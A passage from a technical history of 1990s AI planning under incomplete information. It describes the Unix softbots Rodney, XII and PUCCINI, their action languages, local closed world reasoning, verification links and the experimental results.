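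Sense Before Closing also requires someone to have identified the dangerous action. In the tool-box task, only closing a box can put a wrench out of reach. In Unix, rm can delete a file that a later goal needs, mv can move it, chmod can make it unreadable, and an ordinary command can overwrite it by writing its output to the same filename. A rule that places sensing before harmful commands needs a list of all of them.

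The assumption of perfect sensing is less of a problem for a softbot than for a robot. Krebsbach and colleagues call it "clearly fictional" for their sensors, but the ls command normally reports the contents of a directory correctly. But the listing can go out of date if another user or program changes the files before the softbot acts, whereas in the tool-box runs only the robot moves objects.

The success rates also don't estimate how often a softbot would make such mistakes. Krebsbach and colleagues deliberately chose the hardest version of the task. Because each bolt was already in its own box, the robot did not have to look for bolts and saw less of the world while working on its early goals. The rates give equal weight to all 27 placements of the wrenches, whereas real files are not scattered at random.

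The figures for extra actions are even harder to apply to softbots, because they come from a robot that could undo its mistakes. With three unknowns, that robot finished the task in 30.8 actions on average, about ten more than a robot that knew everything at the start. A softbot that has deleted the only copy of a file can't recover it by taking extra actions.

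## XII (1994): running Unix commands while still planning

BUMP controlled a simulated robot, but the softbots at the University of Washington ran commands on a real Unix system. Oren Etzioni launched the project in 1991, and *Building Softbots for UNIX*, by Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, describes its first fully working softbot, Rodney. They preferred software to robots because software experiments cost less and avoid problems such as sensor noise, but still take place in a real environment. XII later replaced Rodney's planner, and the project extended the softbot from Unix to the Internet.

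Rodney had four main parts. The goal manager took requests from the user and passed goals to the planner, which interleaved planning and execution. The model manager stored the softbot's beliefs about the world and its descriptions of commands. The executor sent commands to the Unix shell, the program that runs typed commands, and interpreted the text that came back. In the later Internet version, XII made up about 25% of the code, and descriptions of commands and services, with other background knowledge, made up about 30% (Etzioni and Weld, 1995, *Intelligent Agents on the Internet*).

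### What users could ask for

Users told the softbot what they wanted, and it chose the commands. They could ask it to watch for an event, such as a new bulletin-board post containing the word "bicycle", or to keep something true, such as every file in a shared directory being readable by their group. They could also ask it to find things and act on them, for example by compressing at midnight every file over 10 megabytes that nobody had changed for a week.

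The planner needed these requests as logical formulas, which few people want to write, so the Internet version let users fill in forms and translated the forms into formulas. Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, give the example of sending the budget memos to Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University. The resulting goal covers every file that is a memo, is about the budget and does not contain the word "draft".

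In this example the softbot starts running commands before the planner has its goal, because it first has to work out who Mitchell is. It runs `finger mitchell@cmu.edu`, which lists everyone with that name at the university, and asks the user to choose if there are several. If the user had not said where Mitchell worked, the softbot could have searched the whole Internet. It therefore first estimates how much work such a search would take, and asks the user for more detail if it would take a lot.

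### Changing a fact and finding it out

To plan with a Unix command, the softbot needs a description of when the command works and what it does. *An Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information* (Etzioni, Hanks and colleagues, 1992) introduced UWL, a language for writing these descriptions. Rodney's programmers had used UWL to describe more than forty commands.

XII's predecessor, SOCRATES, also used UWL and interleaved planning with execution in Unix. In *Leap Before You Look*, Golden attributes SOCRATES to a 1992 report by Neal Lesh. Lesh also worked on Rodney, so SOCRATES was probably Rodney's planner. XII's action language combined UWL with features of ADL, which can describe effects on every object of a given kind.

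UWL labels each causal effect "cause" and each observational effect "observe". For example, `wc` has only observational effects, since it counts the characters, words and lines in a file for the softbot. In the description, run-time variables such as `!word` stand for these numbers. They get their values when the command runs and do much the same job as IPEM's Ivars. A causal effect can also remove information. In XII, compressing a file makes its length unknown, because the command changes the length and the softbot can't predict the new one from the description.

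Goals and preconditions have labels too. The softbot may achieve a "satisfy" goal by any means. If it needs to be in the root directory, it can check whether it is already there with `pwd`, which reports the current directory, or move there with `cd`. For a "find-out" goal, the softbot must learn whether something is true without changing it.

Etzioni and colleagues illustrate why the distinction matters with the example of a user who wants to delete a file called core-dump. The softbot has to find out which file has that name. If the planner treated this as an ordinary goal, it could achieve it by renaming paper.tex to core-dump, and the softbot would then delete the user's paper. Labelling the condition "find-out" rules out the renaming.

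UWL also has a "hands-off" label, which forbids the plan from changing a condition at all. A user could apply it to the existence of every file to stop Rodney from deleting any. It is a stronger safeguard than "find-out", but someone has to decide in advance which conditions need it.

### The LS operator line by line

An operator is a planner's description of a command. Golden and colleagues published XII's full operator for `ls`, and the table goes through it in order. Names starting with `?` are ordinary variables, which the planner can fill in while planning, and names starting with `!` are run-time variables.

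| Part of the operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `LS ((directory ?d) (path ?dp))` | The command applies to a directory, ?d, with the path ?dp |
| `satisfy (current.shell csh)` | The softbot must be using the C shell |
| `satisfy (current.dir ?d)` | The shell must be in that directory |
| `satisfy (protection ?d readable)` | The softbot must have permission to read it |
| `find-out (pathname ?d ?dp)` | The softbot must know its path |
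| `forall ((file !f) :in (parent.dir $ ?d))` | The effects below apply to every file in the directory |
| `exists ((path !p) (name !n))` | Each file has a path and a name |
| `observe (parent.dir !f ?d)` | The softbot learns that the file is in the directory |
| `observe (pathname !f !p)` | It learns the file's path |
| `observe (filename !f !n)` | It learns the file's name |
| `execute-unix-command ("ls -a")` | Send this text to the shell |
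| `sense-func (!f !n !p) (ls-sense ?dp)` | Use the function ls-sense to turn the reply into values for the run-time variables |

The first three preconditions are "satisfy" goals, so the planner may change the world to meet them. It can move to the directory, or change the permissions if it can't read the directory. The path is the only thing it must learn without changing. So although `ls` has no causal effects of its own, the steps that prepare for it may.

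The "forall" line lets one description cover any number of files, so the planner can use it without knowing whether the directory is empty or holds a thousand files.

The last two lines connect the plan to the shell. `ls -a` does not name a directory, so Unix lists whichever directory the shell is in, which is why the operator needs the `current.dir` precondition. The `-a` option includes hidden files. The reply contains only names, so `ls-sense` presumably uses the directory's path to work out each file's path. The model manager then stores the results as separate facts, such as that a.dvi is in /papers.

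Rodney's operator for `wc` follows the same pattern but uses the labels differently. They require the softbot to find out which directory contains the file and then make that the current directory. The softbot can't meet the first condition by moving the file to the shell's current directory.

A sensing command can also need facts that only another sensing command can provide. The Internet service `netfind` looks up a person's email address, but it needs their city or institution as well as their name. To find David McAllester's address, the softbot could search bibliographic databases for one of his technical reports, read his institution from the entry and then run `netfind`.

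### Where execution enters the loop

XII extends UCPOP, a partial-order planner that assumed complete information, and takes its method of interleaving from IPEM. Golden sets out the main loop of PUCCINI, the later version of XII, as follows:

1. If no goals remain open, no causal links are under threat and every action in the plan has run, report success.
2. Otherwise, do one of three things: work on an open goal, deal with a threat, or execute an action and update the record of the world.
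3. Return to step 1.

At step 2, the planner can execute an action instead of doing either of the two ordinary kinds of planning work. Only execution changes the record of the world. The other two add steps, links and constraints to the plan using facts and descriptions the planner already has, so they can't supply the names of files it has never seen.

As in IPEM, a plan with an action still to run counts as unfinished. The loop doesn't specify the order of the three options in step 2, but XII, like IPEM by default, left execution until last. Rodney's planner instead started each round by passing the current plan to a separate function, which chose the steps to execute, if any. If the function never chose a step, the program behaved like SNLP, the conventional planner on which Etzioni and colleagues based it.

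After a command succeeded, Rodney updated its record of the world, removed the step from the plan and linked the goal it supported directly to the current state. If the command revealed several objects, the planner treated them as alternatives. For example, to find a file with more than 5,000 words, the planner could get file names with `ls`, count the words in the first file with `wc`, and go back to try the next if that file was too short.

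A command can run correctly and still not support its goal. If the softbot runs `pwd` to confirm that it is already in the root directory and finds that it isn't, the planner backtracks and tries another way of getting there. It also backtracks when a command fails. Etzioni and colleagues note that a failure suggests a mistake in either the operator or the softbot's beliefs, but Rodney does not investigate which.

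XII could search for a long time while running very few commands. Golden later ran it on a set of typical softbot goals, using a Sun SPARCstation 20, and it solved four of them. The easiest took 30 partial plans, one executed action and just over a second. The hardest took 3,619 partial plans, 11 executed actions and about ten minutes, of which about nine were spent planning.

The project's members changed their assessment of the planner's efficiency. In 1994, Etzioni and Weld wrote that efficiency had not been a problem in practice. Their planner accepted heuristics for which options to prefer and which to avoid. Shaked and Weld (2003), in *Heuristics for Planning in Domains with Unbounded, Incomplete Information*, wrote that XII and PUCCINI had needed such rules for their domain and did not scale well. Even with interleaving, the planners still had to search through many ways of getting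 and using a directory listing.

### Printing every file in /papers

Golden and colleagues use the goal of printing every file in /papers to show how XII handles a set whose members it doesn't know. Suppose that the shell starts in another directory and that the softbot has permission to read /papers and knows its path. XII could then proceed as follows:

1. The goal is for every file in /papers to have been printed. XII has no record of any files there, but it has no record that the directory is empty either. It therefore adds a subgoal of knowing every file in the directory, which it represents as local closed world information.
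2. The LS operator can achieve this subgoal, so XII adds it to the plan with /papers as the directory. The shell is in the wrong place, so XII adds `cd /papers` as well.
3. XII runs `cd /papers` and then `ls -a`. The reply contains two names, a.dvi and b.dvi, which XII adds to its record of the world.
4. XII now replaces the original goal with printed(a.dvi) ∧ printed(b.dvi), where ∧ means "and". Golden and colleagues call this list of individual goals the universal base.
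5. XII plans a print command for each file. This is ordinary planning, because both files are now known.
6. XII runs the two commands. Nothing remains open, threatened or unexecuted, so it reports success.

Before step 3, XII could not have written a complete plan with the operators in this example, even with run-time variables. Those variables allow a complete plan for one unknown file, since the plan can search for the file, call the result `!f` and print `!f`. But the number of files in /papers is also unknown. The plan needs one print step per file, and XII has no single step that means "repeat this for each name".

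If the listing is empty, the universal base contains no goals, so XII can stop without printing anything.

Whether XII needs a listing depends partly on how the programmer has described the commands. A person at a Unix terminal could type `lpr *` and print the whole directory without knowing what was in it. Rodney's print command took one file at a time, and the /papers example assumes that XII's did too. With a suitable operator for `lpr *`, XII could have planned the whole job before running anything.

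Other requests require a listing no matter how the programmer describes the commands. One was to get all technical reports by the researcher Kambhampati that were not already stored locally. Etzioni and Weld report that XII first ran commands to find Kambhampati's computer, then connected to it to see which reports were available and checked which of them the user already had. It planned the commands to copy the missing files only after these steps. The file-transfer program `ftp` could not select the missing reports itself because it had no information about which reports were stored locally.

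Rodney could already handle sets of files, but it did so outside the planner. Its goal manager ran `ls` and gave the planner the same goal once for each file it listed. Etzioni and colleagues considered this effectively the same as a goal about every file. But a planner that receives the goals one at a time can't look for conflicts between them before it starts. In XII, the goals for a.dvi and b.dvi belong to one plan, so if a step for one file would interfere with a step for the other, XII can detect the threat and reorder the steps.

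### One command for every file

XII does not need to list a directory's files if one of its operators already covers them all. For example, the effect of `chmod g+r *` directly matches the goal of making every file in a directory group-readable, so XII does not have to split the goal into one part for each file and can finish the plan before running anything.

XII then has to protect the result without a list of the files it covers, so it uses a single causal link for the whole condition, "every file in this directory is group-readable". A step threatens the link if it could make one of the files unreadable to the group. A step that adds a file to the directory is also a threat, because the new file might not be group-readable.

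Suppose the directory is /tex and another part of the plan creates a file there called new.tex. XII can put that step before `chmod`, so that the command also covers the new file, or after the step that needs the files to be readable. Instead of reordering steps, it can also add a goal that new.tex must either be group-readable or not be in /tex by the time the files need to be readable.

Golden and colleagues give a general form of this repair. Suppose that the set consists of everything with the properties P, Q and so on up to Z, and that the goal is for every member to have the property S. If a step gives an object called foo the property P, foo may have joined the set. XII can then add the goal

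S(foo) ∨ ¬Q(foo) ∨ … ∨ ¬Z(foo),

where ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". Either foo has the required property, or it lacks at least one of the others and so is not in the set. In the example, P is being a file, Q is being in /tex and S is being group-readable.

XII can also divide a set and use different methods for different parts, which Golden and colleagues call partitioning. This can take a lot of computation, because in the worst case the planner has to consider dividing the set by every property in its description of the domain.

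### When the softbot's facts are out of date

XII's model of the world may be incomplete, but Golden and colleagues assume that everything in it is correct and that no hidden changes make it wrong while XII is working. They say the world changes more slowly than XII "plans and executes". This is a strong assumption on a shared Unix system, especially when planning can take nine minutes. Etzioni and colleagues had already pointed out that Unix users continually log in and out and rename or delete files.

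The softbot itself did not rely entirely on these assumptions. It gave its beliefs expiry times and could recover from errors caused by incorrect information. Golden and colleagues mention both features in a footnote but do not explain how they worked.

Expiry times and error recovery would catch different mistakes. Suppose XII has listed a.dvi and b.dvi, and another user deletes b.dvi before the softbot prints it. The print command fails, and the softbot can respond to the error. If the other user instead adds c.dvi, no command fails. XII prints only the two files it listed and reports success, unless its record that it has seen the whole directory expires first. A shorter expiry time makes this mistake less likely, but the softbot has to run `ls` more often.

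XII also depends on accurate operators. The asterisk in `chmod g+r *` normally leaves out hidden files, whose names begin with a dot. If the operator's effect covers every file in the directory, XII will record the hidden ones as group-readable even though the command did not change them. The command would return no error, because it worked as Unix specifies.

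## How XII knew when it had looked enough

A planner that acts to learn also needs a way to tell when more looking is pointless. When a sensing command did not support its goal, Rodney's planner went back to alternatives it had not yet tried, and there is nearly always another one in Unix or on the Internet.

Golden and colleagues give the example of a softbot that has to find an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to San Francisco for less than $80. It contacts the airline and finds no such fare. That should end the search, but a softbot that doesn't know the airline lists all its own flights will go on to try travel agents. One agency may appear in several directories with several phone numbers, so the softbot may contact it again and again.

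Each attempt can also involve much more than one command. Etzioni and colleagues' description of `wc` for Rodney gives the command six preconditions, four of which are facts to find out, such as the file's name and directory. Finding these out may take further sensing commands, so the wasted work can grow exponentially with the length of the information-gathering plan. With three ways to carry out each stage of a four-stage plan, the planner has 3^4 = 81 combinations to try before it can give up.

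A programmer could avoid this by allowing only one sensing command for each kind of fact. But the softbot may be unable to meet that command's preconditions, in which case it should try another command. XII needed to tell whether a search had failed to get an answer or had established that the answer was no.

### True, false or unknown

XII makes this distinction with local closed world information, or LCW. It keeps one database of individual facts, for example that paper.tex is in /tex, and another of LCW formulas, which record where the first database is complete.

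Let P be a statement with variables, such as "file f is in /tex". LCW(P) means that the database of facts contains every true statement made by filling in P's variables. In XII's notation, LCW(parent.dir(f, /tex)) means that the database includes every file in /tex. A formula can also combine conditions, so LCW(parent.dir(f, /tex) ∧ length(f, l)) means that the database includes every file in /tex together with its length.

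To answer a query, XII first looks for the statement in the database of facts and returns the recorded value if it finds one. If it doesn't, XII checks whether the LCW formulas cover the statement. If they do, the statement is false, because the database would have contained it if it were true. Otherwise the answer is unknown.

Suppose XII has listed /tex and found only paper.tex and proofs.tex, and has never listed /papers. It would answer three queries as follows.

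| Query | In the database of facts? | Covered by LCW? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is paper.tex in /tex? | Yes, as true | No need to check | True |
| Is foo in /tex? | No | Yes | False |
| Is foo in /papers? | No | No | Unknown |

XII can also combine LCW formulas. If it has complete lists of the files in /tex and the files owned by the user Smith, it can work out which files in /tex belong to Smith without running another command.

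### Gaining and losing LCW

Programmers did not have to write LCW effects into each operator, because XII added them automatically. The LS operator's effects applied to every file in the directory, so after running `ls -a` in /tex, XII had LCW on the directory's contents and on the files' names and paths.

Some commands give LCW on a single value. XII has a rule that each file has only one word count, so when `wc paper.tex` returns 42, XII records both that count and the fact that there are no others to find.

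Observational effects can only add LCW, while causal effects can add or remove it. Deleting every file in /tex gives XII complete information about the directory's contents, even if it had never listed them. Compressing one file there makes that file's length unknown, so XII loses LCW on the lengths of all the files in /tex but keeps LCW on which files are there.

Moving a file into a directory can also remove LCW. If XII knows the length of every file in /papers and then moves in a file whose length it doesn't know, it no longer knows all the lengths. Moving a file out preserves LCW, since XII still knows the lengths of the remaining files.

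In *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning*, Babaian and Schmolze criticise LCW because it can't record exceptions. Suppose a softbot knows every PostScript file in /tex, then moves in a file called fig, whose type it doesn't know. It now knows every PostScript file there except possibly fig. LCW can't express this, so the softbot has to discard the formula, and with it the information that other files in the directory are not PostScript. Their representation, PSIPLAN, would keep that information and add fig as an exception. A planner could then check one file instead of searching the directory again.

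Their other criticism is that LCW reasoning is incomplete, meaning it sometimes fails to draw a conclusion that follows from what the softbot knows. Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas's *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption* later presented a complete, tractable method. When XII misses a conclusion, it treats a known fact as unknown, so it will probably run an extra sensing command rather than form a false belief. Babaian and Schmolze point out that sensing can make up for the missed conclusion only if a suitable command exists and does not use too many resources.

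### Protecting what the plan needs to know

One part of a plan may destroy information that another part depends on. Suppose a user wants to know the lengths of all the files in /papers and also wants myfile.txt compressed. XII can get the lengths with `ls -la`, but if myfile.txt is in /papers, compressing it would make its length unknown. XII therefore protects the information with an LCW link, which works like a causal link but has an LCW formula as its condition.

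A step threatens the link if it could fall between the link's two ends and would either make part of the information unknown or add something to the set that the formula covers. XII can reorder the steps, as it does for other threats, here by putting the compression before `ls -la` or after the step that uses the lengths. Once `ls -la` has run, only the second ordering is possible. If the step would do this only under certain conditions, XII can also add a goal of preventing those conditions.

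LCW links allow two more repairs. Golden and colleagues call one of them shrinking, which means making sure that the affected object is outside the set. If myfile.txt is not in /papers, compressing it does not affect what XII knows about the lengths there. For a link that protects LCW(P(x) ∧ Q(x) ∧ … ∧ Z(x)), if a step makes P(foo) true or unknown, XII can add the goal

¬Q(foo) ∨ … ∨ ¬Z(foo),

which means that foo lacks at least one of the other properties. XII treats this as something to achieve, so it could apparently meet the goal by moving the file elsewhere as well as by finding that it was never in /papers.

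The other repair, enlarging, applies when a step adds something to the set. If a step moves xii.tex into /papers, XII can add the goal of learning that file's length, which makes the information complete again. In general, if the step makes P(foo) true, the new goal is

LCW(Q(foo) ∧ … ∧ Z(foo)).

These repairs give the planner more options to search through. Each threat adds at most as many options as there are conditions in the formula, which never had more than three in the Unix operators.

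### Three points at which XII drops a sensing step

When XII has LCW on a goal, it should not plan, prepare for or run sensing actions for that goal. This rule applies whether the goal is true or false, so XII can stop looking for something that isn't there. XII can still plan actions that change the world. For example, if it knows that a file is not group-readable and the user wants it to be, it can skip checking the permissions and plan a `chmod`.

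XII can apply the rule at three points:

1. **When choosing an action.** In option pruning, XII checks for LCW as it lists the actions that could achieve a goal, and leaves out the sensing actions if it has LCW. Shaked and Weld give the example of an agent looking for a PDF file. After it has listed the root directory and found none, `ls` on that directory is no longer among its options, though it can still list a subdirectory or make a PDF from an existing file.
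2. **After planning has moved on.** XII may gain LCW after it has made its list of options. Suppose a goal concerns the files in some directory ?d that XII has not yet chosen. Knowing everything in /tex doesn't make sensing redundant at this stage, because ?d could be another directory. If the planner later sets ?d to /tex, the existing LCW covers the goal and XII can drop the sensing actions. The same thing can happen when another command returns the information. Golden and colleagues call this post hoc pruning.
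3. **Just before running the action.** In execution pruning, XII looks at every goal that a sensing step supports. If it has LCW on all of them, it skips the step and links those goals directly to its database of facts. If even one goal isn't covered, the step still has to run.

Execution pruning is the simplest of the three, but it comes too late to prevent all the waste. By the time XII finds that an `ls` is redundant, it may already have planned and run a `cd` to reach the directory, and may even have changed the directory's permissions to make it readable. Option pruning avoids these steps because XII never adds the `ls` that needs them, so it can save time and prevent needless changes to the world.

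XII sometimes has to revisit a pruning decision. If it has left `ls` out of its options and a later step destroys the LCW that made `ls` redundant, it has to work out the options again. It therefore records these decisions, which Golden and colleagues say is complex to do both efficiently and correctly.

*Time-Saving Tips for Problem Solving with Incomplete Information* (Genesereth and Nourbakhsh, 1993) takes a different approach to redundant sensing. It gives rules for ignoring branches that offer no more information than another branch and for ending a search before it reaches the goal. Golden and colleagues note that it has no equivalent of LCW.

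### The 1994 experiment

To measure the effect of LCW, Golden and colleagues connected XII to the Unix softbot and gave it two sets of problems, once with LCW and once without. The goals were simple file searches and moves, such as finding a file with more than 5,000 words that contained the word "theorem". The softbot ran real commands, including `ls`, `wc`, `grep` and `mv`. It had up to 100 seconds of processor time for each problem.

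One set had 22 problems, of which 13 were solvable. The other had 14, all solvable. The table gives the totals for each set.

| Problem set | Version | Plans examined | Steps executed | Processor time (seconds) | Problems unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 problems | With LCW | 420 | 55 | 109 | 0 |
| 22 problems | Without LCW | 3,707 | 724 | 966 | 8 |
| 14 problems | With LCW | 373 | 55 | 94 | 0 |
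| 14 problems | Without LCW | 1,002 | 140 | 160 | 1 |

On the set of 22 problems, the softbot without LCW executed 13 times as many steps as the one with it. On the 14 solvable problems, it executed about two and a half times as many. In a typical file search, the softbot without LCW ran 16 redundant `ls` commands and six redundant `pwd` commands, while the one with LCW ran no redundant sensing commands.

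The difference between the two sets suggests that LCW helped most when there was nothing to find. A softbot can stop as soon as it finds a suitable file, but it has to rule out every other way of looking before it can conclude that none exists. Golden and colleagues report that the version with LCW failed quickly on impossible goals, while the version without it did a massive search and ran many redundant commands.

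The counts for the softbot without LCW leave out anything it would have done after the 100-second limit, so they understate the work it needed to finish. The processor times also depend heavily on a few problems. If the total for the set of 22 counts each unfinished problem as 100 seconds, those eight problems account for 800 of the 966 seconds. On the same assumption, the softbot without LCW took about 60 seconds to solve 13 of the 14 solvable problems. With LCW it took 94 seconds to solve all 14, so one problem could account for all the time saved on that set. The reduction in executed steps is probably the better measure, particularly for a softbot whose commands may be slow or costly.

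LCW also takes time to maintain. Golden and colleagues put this overhead at less than 15% for each plan the softbot examined. The total times for the set of 22 are consistent with that, since both versions took about 0.26 seconds per plan. For the set of 14, however, the softbot took about 0.25 seconds per plan with LCW and 0.16 without. The plans may have differed, or using LCW may have taken extra time beyond maintaining the database. That database was small, averaging 155 formulas, with a maximum of 167.

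Golden and colleagues started each experiment with both databases empty but did not clear them between problems. The softbot could therefore use what it had learned from earlier requests, which helps explain why it needed only 55 steps for 22 problems. Someone making a single request to a newly started softbot would benefit less from this.

The experiment also compared LCW with only one alternative, having no LCW. A simple list of commands the softbot had already run might have prevented some of the 16 redundant `ls` calls. It would be less useful after a file had moved, and it would not show that one command had already provided the information another was meant to get. SOCRATES, the planner in which the Washington group first noticed redundant sensing, already had a limited form of LCW that avoided it in many cases. The published results do not show how much XII improved on that limited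 form.

Golden and colleagues also did not count premature actions. Some of the tests involved `mv`, which changes the world, but a useful move would count as one step, and so would a move that put a file out of reach of a later goal. Their figures therefore can't be compared with BUMP's success rates. LCW can reduce the number of actions a softbot takes, but it does not help the softbot decide whether a necessary action is safe to run early.

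The results also depend on the softbot's information being correct. If another user adds a file to /papers after XII has listed the directory, XII's record is outdated. Another `ls` could correct it, but LCW leads XII to treat that command as redundant. Golden and colleagues did not test how well the softbot's expiry times limited such mistakes, and they left it to future work to remove the assumption that the information is correct.

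## PUCCINI (1998): acting first and verifying afterwards

LCW kept XII from searching for too long. Many other planners for incomplete information sometimes could not start a search at all, because they required the agent to know in advance that an action would work, and most steps in a search turn up nothing. Golden presented PUCCINI, a planner without this requirement, at the AIPS planning conference in 1998. It was a new version of XII and controlled the Internet softbot.

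Golden compares the softbot to Pinocchio, who hunts for food in boxes and drawers and under the bed before finding an egg in a pile of sweepings. No single place was likely to contain food, but it made sense to keep looking.

### What an agent must know before it acts

The requirement goes back to work on when an agent can be said to be able to do something. Moore (1980), in *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action*, uses the example of a locked safe. Suppose the combination is 11-22-33. Anyone who can turn a dial can dial 11-22-33, and the safe will then open, but it would be misleading to say that anyone can open the safe. For an agent to be able to achieve a goal with a simple action, Moore requires two kinds of knowledge:

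1. The agent knows what the action is. "Dial the combination" does not tell someone what to do unless they know the combination.
2. The agent knows that performing the action will achieve the goal.

Golden takes these two knowledge preconditions from a later paper, *A Formal Theory Of Knowledge and Action* (Moore, 1985). PUCCINI meets the first automatically because it executes only commands with every value filled in. It can execute "dial 31-24-15" but not "dial the combination of the safe".

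Golden drops the second requirement. Suppose a user wants to know whether the safe's combination is 31-24-15. The obvious test is to dial it and see whether the safe opens. But if the agent may dial a number only when it knows the number is right, it must already know the answer before it can run the test.

The same problem affects `ls`. Running `ls /papers` gives information about the file aips.tex only if aips.tex is in /papers. An agent that had to know this first could use `ls` only to find files whose location it already knew. It could also make the condition true by moving aips.tex into /papers, but that would not help a user who wants to know where the file is.

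Moore had already explained how an agent can learn from a test. For example, someone who dips litmus paper into a solution sees only the paper's colour, but can work out whether the solution is acid if they know that the test took place and how the colour depends on acidity. Moore's theory also covers an agent who reads a combination from a piece of paper and then dials it. But the theory was for reasoning about a given plan, and Moore did not try to make a program generate such plans.

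Golden argues that an action's description should not include knowledge preconditions when the action's effects depend only on the state of the world. For example, the right combination opens a safe whether the agent knew it or guessed it. Most simple machines and software commands work this way. More abstract actions often do not, because each one stands for a rough plan that the agent needs further knowledge to carry out.

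### Looking someone up with `finger`

PUCCINI's operators have two types of precondition. A primary precondition must hold before the command can run. For example, the softbot must be using the right shell. A secondary precondition must hold for a particular effect to occur. In the operator for `ls`, the softbot observes a file only if the file is in the directory. The planner can ensure that a secondary precondition holds beforehand, but it doesn't have to.

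The Unix command `finger` takes one piece of text and returns the first name, last name and user ID of everyone who matches it on any of the three. If the softbot wants Oren Etzioni's user ID and already knows his name, it can confirm in advance that `finger` will match him. But if it has to find the person whose user ID is "map" and knows nothing about any users, it can't confirm that such a person exists before running the command. If it recorded that one exists anyway, it could introduce a false belief, and it would also conclude that it already had the answer.

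PUCCINI can handle the request as follows:

1. It adds `finger map` to the plan, because the command can reveal a person's user ID.
2. It assumes the secondary precondition, that someone has the user ID "map".
3. It links this assumption to an observation that will test it. Here the same command provides the observation, since its reply includes user IDs.
4. It runs the command. If the reply lists someone with the user ID "map", the assumption was true and the softbot has found the person. Otherwise, the softbot knows that the assumption was false.

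The goal in this example is labeled "initially", a label added in PUCCINI's action language to those XII used. It means that the softbot must learn what was true when the user made the request, so it can't meet the goal by giving somebody a new user ID. Once it has the answer, it may change the fact, so a user can ask it to find the file currently named paper.tex and rename it kr.tex.

### Printing a file and checking the queue

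The observation can also come from a later command. One of Golden's test goals was to print a document in colour and report the status of the print job. `lpr` sends a file to the printer but returns no information about the job, so the softbot needs a second command, `lpq`, which lists the jobs in the print queue. It can't check the job before running `lpr` because the job doesn't exist yet. Golden writes that this problem had stumped the softbot team from the beginning.

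PUCCINI solves it with a verification link, which has four parts:

| Part of the link | In the printing example |
|---|---|
| The action that relies on an assumption | `lpr` |
| The assumed condition | The job reaches the print queue |
| The observation that will check it | The job appears in the list |
| The action that provides the observation | `lpq` |

The planner assumes the condition holds, runs `lpr`, and then runs `lpq` to find out whether it did. The check has to be an observation because the condition had to hold when `lpr` ran, so making it true later would not help.

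The planner also has to protect the condition between the two actions, or the later observation could be misleading about what was true earlier. If another step removed the job from the queue after `lpr`, an empty list would no longer show that the job had failed to arrive. PUCCINI treats such a step as a threat to the link, but this protects the condition only from the softbot's own steps. A printer also removes jobs from the queue when it finishes them, so if a short document printed before `lpq` ran, the softbot might conclude that `lpr` had failed and print a second copy.

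Verification links required only a small change to the planner. An ordinary link from an observation to a condition requires the observation to come before the action that needs the condition. For secondary preconditions, PUCCINI leaves the order open, so the same link can represent looking before acting or checking afterwards. The planner can delay choosing the order until another part of the plan determines it or the steps are about to be executed.

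### Holding back the steps that depend on a guess

The softbot can't determine whether `lpr` created a print job until it runs `lpq`. PUCCINI therefore records the job's existence as unknown and changes it to true only after the check succeeds.

It also restricts the order of later steps. Suppose an action A has an effect that rests on an assumption, a later action V may verify the assumption, and a third action S needs A's effect as a primary precondition. PUCCINI then requires S to come after V. For example, a step that sends the user the print job's number needs the job to exist, so it has to wait for `lpq`. If V's observation rests on another assumption, S must also wait for the action that checks that assumption.

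PUCCINI can't skip the check because, like XII, it doesn't report success until every planned command, such as `lpq`, has run. If the check fails, the plan fails, and the softbot has to try something else. Golden was working on a version that could prepare branches for such failures.

PUCCINI can choose freely between planning and executing in each round. In *leap fall look hope!*, a short review for a graduate seminar, Shaked (2003) complained that the PUCCINI paper gave no heuristics for deciding when to execute a partial plan and when to look for a better one. The paper also gave no guidance on how soon a verifying action should follow the action it checks.

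A later planner, described in Babaian's *Hypothetical Planning*, made this decision more systematically. Babaian objects that treating execution as one free choice among several makes a planner's behaviour depend on how the programmer implements that choice. Babaian's planner runs a sensing action only when it needs a fact it does not have, and it tries plans with the fewest guesses first. For instance, a plan to download a research paper might guess that the author's homepage has a copy and that a known index lists the homepage's address. That plan contains two guesses in a row, so the planner considers it only after plans with one or none. In the bibliography assistant that used this method, the planner could not search all plans with up to two guesses at once, but it succeeded when it started with plans that had none and worked upwards. In the download example, the planner also runs the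 query that tests a guess before the download that depends on it, whereas PUCCINI allows the download to come first.

### The test on ten goals

Golden tested PUCCINI on ten typical requests. The requests involved finding web pages, phone numbers and files, and compiling, displaying, printing, compressing and changing the permissions of files. One was to display every page linked from both Dan Weld's and Oren Etzioni's homepages.

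| Version of PUCCINI | When it could check a secondary precondition | Goals solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | Before the action, through the action itself, or afterwards | 10 |
| Without flexible ordering | Before the action or through the action itself | 8 |
| Without verification links | Only before the action | 2 |

Flexible ordering did not add to the planner's search in this test, despite a concern that it would create too many options. On the eight goals that both of the first two versions solved, the two versions examined the same number of partial plans and executed the same number of actions.

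Golden had written the operators for `ls` and `finger` assuming that an action could check its own precondition, so they were almost impossible to use in the version without verification links. With different operators, that version might have solved more than two of the goals.

Golden therefore also ran XII, whose operators did not rely on verification links. Three of the ten goals needed commands that XII's operators did not cover, which left seven. The times in the table include both planning and running the commands.

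| Goal | PUCCINI: plans examined | PUCCINI: actions | PUCCINI: seconds | XII: plans examined | XII: actions | XII: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 3 | 2.1 | Not solved | – | – |
| 2 | 40 | 3 | 1.1 | Not solved | – | – |
| 3 | 19 | 1 | 1.2 | 30 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 721 | 6 | 61.9 | 187 | 8 | 43.9 |
| 7 | 565 | 10 | 24.2 | 3,619 | 11 | 602.8 |
| 9 | 321 | 4 | 8.6 | Not solved | – | – |
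| 10 | 797 | 6 | 29.2 | 792 | 6 | 87.1 |

XII failed on goals 1 and 2 because it could not express "initially". It also could not solve goal 9, the printing request, without verification links.

Golden warns readers to take the comparison "with a grain of salt" because the two planners used different action descriptions. The results for individual goals support this caution. PUCCINI was about 25 times as fast as XII on goal 7, but the version without flexible ordering did equally well, so checking afterwards with a separate command can't explain the difference. PUCCINI needed flexible ordering to solve goal 4, but XII solved it faster and without any verification links, presumably because its programmers had described the commands in a way that avoided the problem.

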